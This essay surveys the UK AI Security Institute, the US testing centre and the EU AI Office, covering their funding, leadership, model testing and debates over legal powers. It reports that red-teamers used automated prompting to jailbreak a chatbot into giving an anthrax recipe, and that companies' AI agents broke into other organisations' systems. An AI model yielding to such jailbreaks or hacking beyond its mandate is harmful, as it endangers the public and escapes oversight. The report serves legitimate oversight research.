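In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By September it was calling this body the Frontier AI Taskforce. On November 2, while Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the science secretary wrote to tell a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming "a more permanent structure", the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce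 Update*). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only a state body could test for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

The institute got its present name on February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced it at a security conference in Munich. Three days earlier, the US vice president, JD Vance, had complained in Paris about "hand-wringing" over AI safety. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's staff were studying weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, not deciding what counts as bias. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office. Little else changed, since the founding document already covered both safety and security. The new name was therefore probably meant partly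 for the US government.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the new name and an agreement for Anthropic to help the British economy grow. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The institute does not promote AI, but the department that oversaw it did. The government's website now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

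### The Vaccine Taskforce model

The government said it was copying the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, chaired that taskforce from May to December 2020 without pay and reported directly to Prime Minister Boris Johnson. She brought in people from drug companies and manufacturing to work with civil servants. A small panel of ministers could approve a purchase quickly, without the usual rounds of departmental review, and the government accepted that it would lose money on vaccines that failed. By December the taskforce had secured about 357 million doses of seven possible vaccines. That month Britain became the first country to start vaccinating the public with a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine.

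These freedoms also drew criticism. Johnson had appointed Bingham, who was married to a Treasury minister, without an open competition, and newspapers attacked the taskforce for spending £670,000 on public relations consultants. The complaints faded once the vaccines worked, and by 2023 politicians of both main parties treated the taskforce as proof that an outsider with the prime minister's support could get things done in Whitehall.

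The AI taskforce copied the vaccine taskforce's outside chair, direct line to the prime minister and looser hiring rules, but it lacked Bingham's bargaining power. She had billions of pounds to spend, and drug companies wanted her orders. The AI taskforce wanted early access to unreleased models and had little to offer in return. For vaccines, a separate medicines regulator judged safety and had the legal power to refuse approval. The AI taskforce had no such regulator to pass its findings to, and the institute still has none.

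### Hogarth and his recruits

Sunak made Ian Hogarth chair in June 2023. Hogarth had co-founded Songkick, a concert-listing company, and had invested in dozens of AI start-ups. That April he had published an essay in the Financial Times arguing for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". He later reported that the department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI when he arrived.

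He first recruited people whom other researchers already respected. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined that autumn, and Geoffrey Irving followed from Google DeepMind. The institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and says it had over 100 by June 2026, in addition to policy and operations staff.

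Pay was the main obstacle to recruitment. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. AI companies have offered some of them packages worth millions. The institute's maximum is still far above normal civil service pay for someone who manages nobody. To reach it, the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary salary, and at the top of the scale the allowance is about half the total. Recruits also get priority use of publicly funded supercomputers and a chance to work on secret material. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to go back to industry.

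Hogarth had a conflict of interest from the start because he was an early investor in Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build such models. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Hogarth told the New York Times that selling had been "expensive" but right. The sale is good evidence of his sincerity, and it removed the most obvious objection to having an investor in charge.

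It did not amount to a system for handling conflicts. The law limits who may chair the HFEA, but not who may chair the AI institute. The institute's leaders mostly come from the companies it tests, and staff who leave can go back to them. Politicians and advisers around the institute have also moved to these companies. Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, after seeking the official advice set out in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). That committee could recommend conditions but not forbid an appointment. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee raised concerns, in a letter published by UK Parliament, about a global lobbying job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit.

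Little so far suggests that these ties have made the institute lenient. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. But outsiders cannot check its work thoroughly, because it shares many results only with the companies and a few government agencies. Staff also sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

### Money and present leadership

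The £100 million of 2023 was start-up money. In 2025 the government allocated the institute £240 million over several years, and by mid-2026 it was receiving £66 million a year. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, this would increase the annual budget by about 60 percent. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year.

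The state provides all of the institute's funding, so the institute depends on ministers, whereas the HFEA depends on fees from the industry. Ministers have funded it generously under three prime ministers from two parties, which is unusual for a new public body, and rising public alarm about AI has made the spending easy to defend.

The institute's leadership has been less stable. Its first director, Oliver Ilott, came from the prime minister's office. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was interim director in the first half of 2026. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI when the institute was founded, was director by September and now shares the job with Nate Burnikell. Hogarth is still chair.

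Until September 2026 Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so she took the institute's findings directly to Downing Street. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of that month for personal reasons. She is now vice-chair and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government did not name a new prime ministerial adviser at the time. Giving one person both roles is quick to arrange, but the arrangement lasts only as long as that person can do both.

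### How the institute tests a model

The institute uses three main kinds of test. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a rough idea of its abilities. In red-teaming, specialists try to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. Human uplift studies, like medical trials, compare two groups, with some volunteers attempting a harmful task with the help of AI and others without it. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested 16 models in its first year.

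In May 2026 a New York Times reporter watched four members of the red team try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused direct requests. The team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied prompts, and eventually it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team had also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute tells companies what it has found, they try to fix the faults, and the team often attacks the models again.

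Other tests measure how much a model can do without human help. In one, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The institute found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026.

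The institute also funds outside research, with more than £15 million in grants. It built Inspect, a software tool for running tests, and gives it away for free. Other governments and some leading developers use Inspect. The institute has also provided the secretariat for Bengio's international review of the science of AI safety.

A company can release a model even if it does badly in these tests. The institute has stated that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. It describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, but the New York Times reported that its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Without that information, they may find that a model behaves dangerously but be unable to work out why, or whether the next version will do the same.

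### Six weeks without the newest models

The institute's access to AI models has always depended on the goodwill of the companies that develop them. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023, and within weeks the three companies had promised to let the British government see their models early. They were slow to keep the promise, and in spring 2024 some were still objecting that testing before release was hard to arrange, or that they could not satisfy every country separately. By that autumn the institute was testing new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

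In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

On September 1 Anthropic launched a new version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let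 it examine models that marked a jump in the industry's capabilities.

Three weeks later it emerged that the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. An official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, officials had either applied it loosely or finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before the British began.

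The request came at an awkward time for Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July and was in New York that week telling the United Nations that the institute should have a leading role in making AI safe. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that the request cast doubt on how much influence the institute would keep.

The White House had withdrawn the request by October 11, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report published in The Straits Times. The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that the institute was evaluating the latest models after working with the developers and the US government (*AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety*, Tech.eu, 2026). The gap had lasted about six weeks.

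The institute's reputation did not prevent it from losing access. Nobody in Washington seems to have complained about its work, but the White House wanted to secure American systems first. In the institute's defence, access came back quickly and the companies had no quarrel with it. But the two companies complied with what was only a request from their own government, and they would probably do so again.

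A British law would have been of limited help. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. For a model on general sale, companies would have had to choose between British customers and the wishes of the White House, and Britain is the smaller market. The IAEA also depends on governments' consent. A written agreement with Washington that gave American officials a short head start and then guaranteed British access would address this risk more directly than a statute.

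### The letter of November 2026

On November 29 the two directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about companies that use AI to build better AI. The institute published it at Burnham's request the next day, as he was due to face questions from senior MPs. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

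Much of their evidence came from the companies. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26 percent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Inc. Russia (2026), which reports these figures, adds that neither set describes full automation, since people still supervise the work.

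De Zoete and Burnikell argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes that those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. The directors also acknowledged that progress could slow if computing power or training data runs short, or because AI has difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of the figures are the developers' own internal estimates.

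The letter also exposes a gap in the institute's main method, testing models before release. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Pre-release testing does not address the risks of that internal use. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the directors also thought clear signs of self-improvement might appear only once the process had begun. A government that first learns about a model at its launch could therefore be too late to act.

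The institute is relying on voluntary measures for now, and promised draft industry standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk. Burnham went further, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

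Two directors at the institute wrote a short technical letter, and within a day Prime Minister Burnham made it the centre of his policy. This is the best evidence that the direct line to the prime minister, copied from Bingham's taskforce, still works. But Burnham wanted to lead on AI safety, and the letter helped him. The directors have no fixed terms or statutory protection, so they would be exposed if a later prime minister disliked what they wrote.

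### Should the institute have legal powers?

In late 2024 the institute wrote that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, and called this a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Labour had won that year's election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. No bill had appeared by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. By October the institute had become more cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to work with the companies on good practice that might later become formal standards.

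The main arguments for keeping testing voluntary are trust and speed. A company risks little by showing an unfinished model to people who cannot fine it or stop its release, and it gets free help finding faults. If a bad result could lead to a penalty, its lawyers would want to control every exchange. The institute can also change its tests as soon as the models change, without consulting on new rules. In August, in remarks reported by ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan defended the results of the voluntary approach, calling Britain's early access to models "really, really unique". He said that the government would consider compulsory testing if necessary but should not be "obsessing only with the mechanism".

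Members of Parliament have become impatient with this. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that no British regulator can test an AI system before its release or block the release of a dangerous one, and it called for a single statutory oversight body (summarised in ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The committee had heard that developers set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

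Byrne's committee also experienced the institute's loose accountability. According to a letter published by UK Parliament, the committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and got no confirmation for almost two months, and the institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. This is a small complaint, but an independent regulator with a statutory duty to report to Parliament would find it harder to treat MPs that way.

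Supporters of legislation disagree about who should hold the new powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) makes the same case, arguing that the institute already has the expertise. Byrne's committee wants a separate regulator that could pause risky training, demand independent checks, block a release or suspend a service. Under its plan, described in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

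The committee has the better plan, because it would give Britain a regulator for AI like the medicines regulator that worked alongside Bingham's taskforce. The institute's scientists could keep working closely with companies without having to decide whether to punish them. Companies would still trust the institute somewhat less than they do now, because a regulator could act on its findings and they would see every test as a possible first step towards enforcement. Drug companies accept this because they cannot sell a medicine otherwise, and AI companies would accept it only if they faced the same restriction.

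The older cases also give reason to doubt that cooperation works best when nobody can impose penalties. American utilities took INPO's private criticism much more seriously after the NRC had closed Peach Bottom. British embryologists obeyed a voluntary licensing body in the 1980s, when Parliament was close to banning their research. AI companies have faced no comparable threat in Britain and have still cooperated more than a sceptic would have predicted in 2023, but testing has been cheap for them and has rarely delayed a product. Nobody knows what they would do if the institute told one of them that a model worth billions was too dangerous to release.

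A narrower law could achieve some of this sooner. Parliament could give the institute a right to see models, including those that companies use only internally, and give its directors fixed terms, while leaving decisions about release for a later bill. The institute would still have no power to punish anyone, so most of the argument from trust would still apply. The European Commission already has broader powers over companies that sell in the EU, so the idea would not be new to developers. But as of October, Narayan had offered only to consider and explore further measures. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

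## The US centre for testing AI models and the Super Intelligence Force

In November 2023, the same month Britain made its AI taskforce permanent, the US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. Much like the British institute, it began by testing models with the developers' consent and had no power to stop a release and no statute of its own. It has since been renamed twice and has had no permanent head since July 2026. White House officials have restricted what it publishes. On October 4, 2026, President Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence.

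### Three names

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and voluntary technical standards. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its first tasks. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, these included writing guidance on red-teaming and on watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. A consortium of more than 200 universities, unions, non-profits and other organisations contributed to the work.

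Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's testing agreements were voluntary, so it had never been able to limit anyone.

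Lutnick's version of the mandate made the centre the main government contact for industry. Its staff would test for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. They would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The last task makes the centre an advocate for companies whose products it tests. This is a mild form of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate, because the centre issues no licences and has no output targets.

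Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objects that the centre has given up the institute's aim of working with academics and civil society as well as companies. But Oduro traces this narrowing to the Biden years. At the institute's first workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security.

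The centre got its third name from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order covers websites, reports and official letters but not statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same as Lutnick's, with "SI" instead of "AI".

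The staff kept testing models under all three names. In April 2026 they evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. A NIST list of the centre's work also includes an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI systems before buying them. Paul Christiano, who previously ran an OpenAI team working on making models do what people intend, joined as head of AI safety in April 2024 and still had the job in July 2026. Wallsten's claim that the government dismantled the institute is therefore too strong, though "repurposed" is fair.

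### The directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, came from the White House National Economic Council in February 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *Elizabeth Kelly Appointed Director of NIST US AI Safety Institute*). Kelly reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*, and left in February 2025. Both companies were still working with the centre in mid-2026. Because the centre has no legal powers, these agreements were probably the most useful thing its first director could have left it.

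In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked somebody else. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that he was already in the job when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's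 supply chain.

Burns came from a company whose models the centre tests, which was a reasonable objection to Burns. A conflict-of-interest rule could have dealt with this by requiring a gap between the two jobs of candidates from any company. The department did not raise the objection. An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce spokesman introduced him in April as the centre's next director. Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios's *Scoop* cited an official who said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within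 weeks, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported on November 8 that the post was still empty.

Raman has a much larger agency to run. NIST's latest budget is $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI and $10 million for the centre, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. The British institute has several times as much.

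### The June order and the halt to publishing

In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to treat frontier models as a security problem. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity 60 days to design a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks. The NSA's director would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

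The same agencies had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company could ask whether its unfinished model was covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government and the company would choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

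The order does not mention the centre. The agencies in charge must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, along with several White House officials. A draft from May left Commerce out of the consultation, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

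About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The staff could still test models and share results inside the government. In May the White House had made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order had told a new group to do work the centre already did.

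OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to have more money and responsibility. The company had a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one. A developer knows what to expect from a civilian office it has worked with for two years, whereas intelligence officials might decide that a model is too risky and slow its release.

AP dates Congress's questions about the publishing halt to August, but Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already complained in June. In a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Budd argued that publishing its findings would help outside researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

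The August letter came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. His main complaint was the narrower one that the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan of July 2025 had told it to study them and publish evaluations "as appropriate" (Khanna, 2026). He also asked why officials had blocked the centre's assessments, yet he cited one it had published in July.

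The centre released at least two assessments within weeks of the June instruction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable model that anyone could download. Later that month the centre and its British counterpart released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. In their tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyber-attacks. Both reports concern Chinese models, which suggests that officials kept the halt for American models but lifted it for foreign ones, or never applied it to them.

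AP's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The centre also still issues guidance. A recent NIST news list includes practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The draft is open for comment until February 2027. But the public no longer gets the centre's independent judgement of the models that most Americans use.

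A security agency can have good reasons to keep such a judgement secret, since a detailed account of what a model can attack may help an attacker. But the British institute quickly published its findings on Mythos, so a useful version can be released. Despite an agreement in September, Cairncross's office also refused in the autumn to give key documents about the testing arrangement itself to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

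The centre had little more influence inside the government. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* reports that in June Commerce made Anthropic block foreign users from its two strongest models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, and that somebody briefed Fall on what it could do. The decision came out of a contest between people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks. They apparently saw little need to listen to the centre, and nobody in the government had a legal duty to. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to help restore access.

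### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer and early autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On September 29 Trump met AI executives at the White House, and several companies signed a voluntary accord. The signatories promised to try to keep their products from hacking and to work with "independent auditors", who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

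The accord made the centre's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies are also supposed to evaluate themselves or hire someone to do it. A company can limit what a private evaluator sees, or stop using that evaluator. It could also refuse testing by the centre, but the centre does not depend on the company for its income.

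Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its leader, Jay Clayton, had become director of national intelligence in August. Clayton was a corporate lawyer for more than two decades. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020 and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive. Sacks, the administration's first "AI czar", was a venture capitalist and had stepped down earlier in the year.

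Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. All four leaders have other full-time jobs. Michael was previously an executive at Uber and Kupor a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Reuters reported that the members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles, and that Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers. None of the people named in these reports works for the Commerce Department, which contains the government's main civilian testers of AI models.

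The task force has to keep the United States ahead in AI and advise on the dangers. Its charter covers threats to banks, power supplies, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biosecurity and civil liberties. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton's group will also consider the drawbacks of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. The task force must report to Trump and Wiles within 120 days, which would be by about February 1, 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

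Clayton has made clear that he thinks promoting AI is more urgent than making it safe. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and in September he rejected calls to pause AI development because other countries would carry on, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* recounts. Combining promotion and safety is less dangerous here than it was at the Atomic Energy Commission, because the task force only advises and cannot approve a doubtful project. But the president will get advice on AI's risks from people he will judge partly by whether America stays ahead.

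Clayton's experience at the SEC may still be useful. He has cited the risk-management methods of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for AI. Both can demand information from companies and punish those that break the rules, and the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while he was chairman. The task force has no comparable powers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that it has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. If Clayton's group recommends compulsory incident reporting, it will have accepted part of her criticism, because a general reporting requirement would probably need a new law.

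### Closer to the White House

On October 12, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, AP reported, citing two former officials, that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

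Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

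The hopeful reading has some support. The British directors' letter of November 2026 shows how much direct access to a head of government can achieve. In June, when the American centre reported through NIST and Commerce, it had little effect on the decision about Anthropic's models. If its officials had been working for Kratsios, they might at least have been present for it. In July Transformer noted reports that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary testing standards, so the White House evidently still wants its expertise.

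The critics are right about the danger, but the centre had already lost much of the independence they want to protect. While the centre was still formally a Commerce office, the White House stopped publications, took down an announcement and, by most accounts, removed Burns. Moving three people makes that control easier to use and harder for outsiders to see, particularly because the arrangement is informal. The three would also report to Cairncross, one of the officials who ordered the halt to publications. In September his office asked American companies to keep new models from the British.

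If the move is about influence, the centre should get a larger budget, a permanent director and a regular role in decisions about releases. If it is about control, the assessments of American models will stay unpublished and the three officials will become White House staff who understand AI. By early November the centre had neither a director nor more money, which supports the critics' view, though a month was too short to expect a new budget.

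### What a law would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although its table of contents still uses the second name. The centre would stay in NIST and make voluntary testing agreements with developers. It would have no power to regulate, and no government could regulate a company's related activities using information the company gave the centre.

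Some clauses seem designed for the troubles of 2026. The White House would have to include the director whenever it brings agencies together on AI policy, and the director could send advice straight to the National Security Council. The director would also decide whether to publish an evaluation, but could not include information from a company without its consent. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and would have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget and goals.

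The bill authorises $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Transformer reports that supporters wanted more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. A larger draft bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST, and have it license private auditors of AI models. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth.

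The centre was easy to change because it had no basis in statute. Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its tasks in a press release, and Cairncross could stop its reports with an instruction that the public learned about from a newspaper. Under the bill, both would have had to work around an act of Congress. The lack of a statute also helps explain why officials could leave the centre out of the June order.

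The quarrel with Anthropic, the rivalry between Commerce and the White House security staff, and a president who dislikes regulation account for most of what happened to the American centre. Its lack of a statute does not explain officials' motives. The British institute has no statute either, yet ministers have kept funding it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a statute, but this did not protect it from Trump's orders and the dismissal of a commissioner in 2025.

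The bill would not have protected Burns's job. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. A director could therefore lose the job immediately after publishing an unwelcome report. The centre would lose its legal basis after five years unless Congress renewed it.

Budd, Khanna and OpenAI have all defended the centre. Carpenter found similarly unusual mixtures of supporters behind agencies that won their autonomy, but the centre's support has not yet made interference politically damaging for the White House. The Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the science committee from January, has named AI as one of her priorities. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that Lofgren also wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money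 is spent". Such a law could protect the centre's $10 million, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override his veto.

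## The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can order an AI company to hand over information about its models, which the British and American testing bodies cannot do. If the company refuses, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine it. The office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, so the 27 politicians who lead the Commission make the final decisions in its most important cases.

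### Why the EU has no AI agency

The European Parliament called in 2017 and again in 2019 for a separate AI agency to supply technical, legal and ethical expertise. In 2021 Stix thought the EU might well create one within ten years, and described four jobs it could do: coordinate others' work, analyse developments, develop policy, or investigate. Stix warned that an agency coordinating all 27 member states could take on too much and react slowly to unexpected events.

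The Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, proposed no such agency. Parliament tried again in 2023, asking for an independent office with its own legal personality. The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which had already founded the AI Office by its own decision and placed it in DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy.

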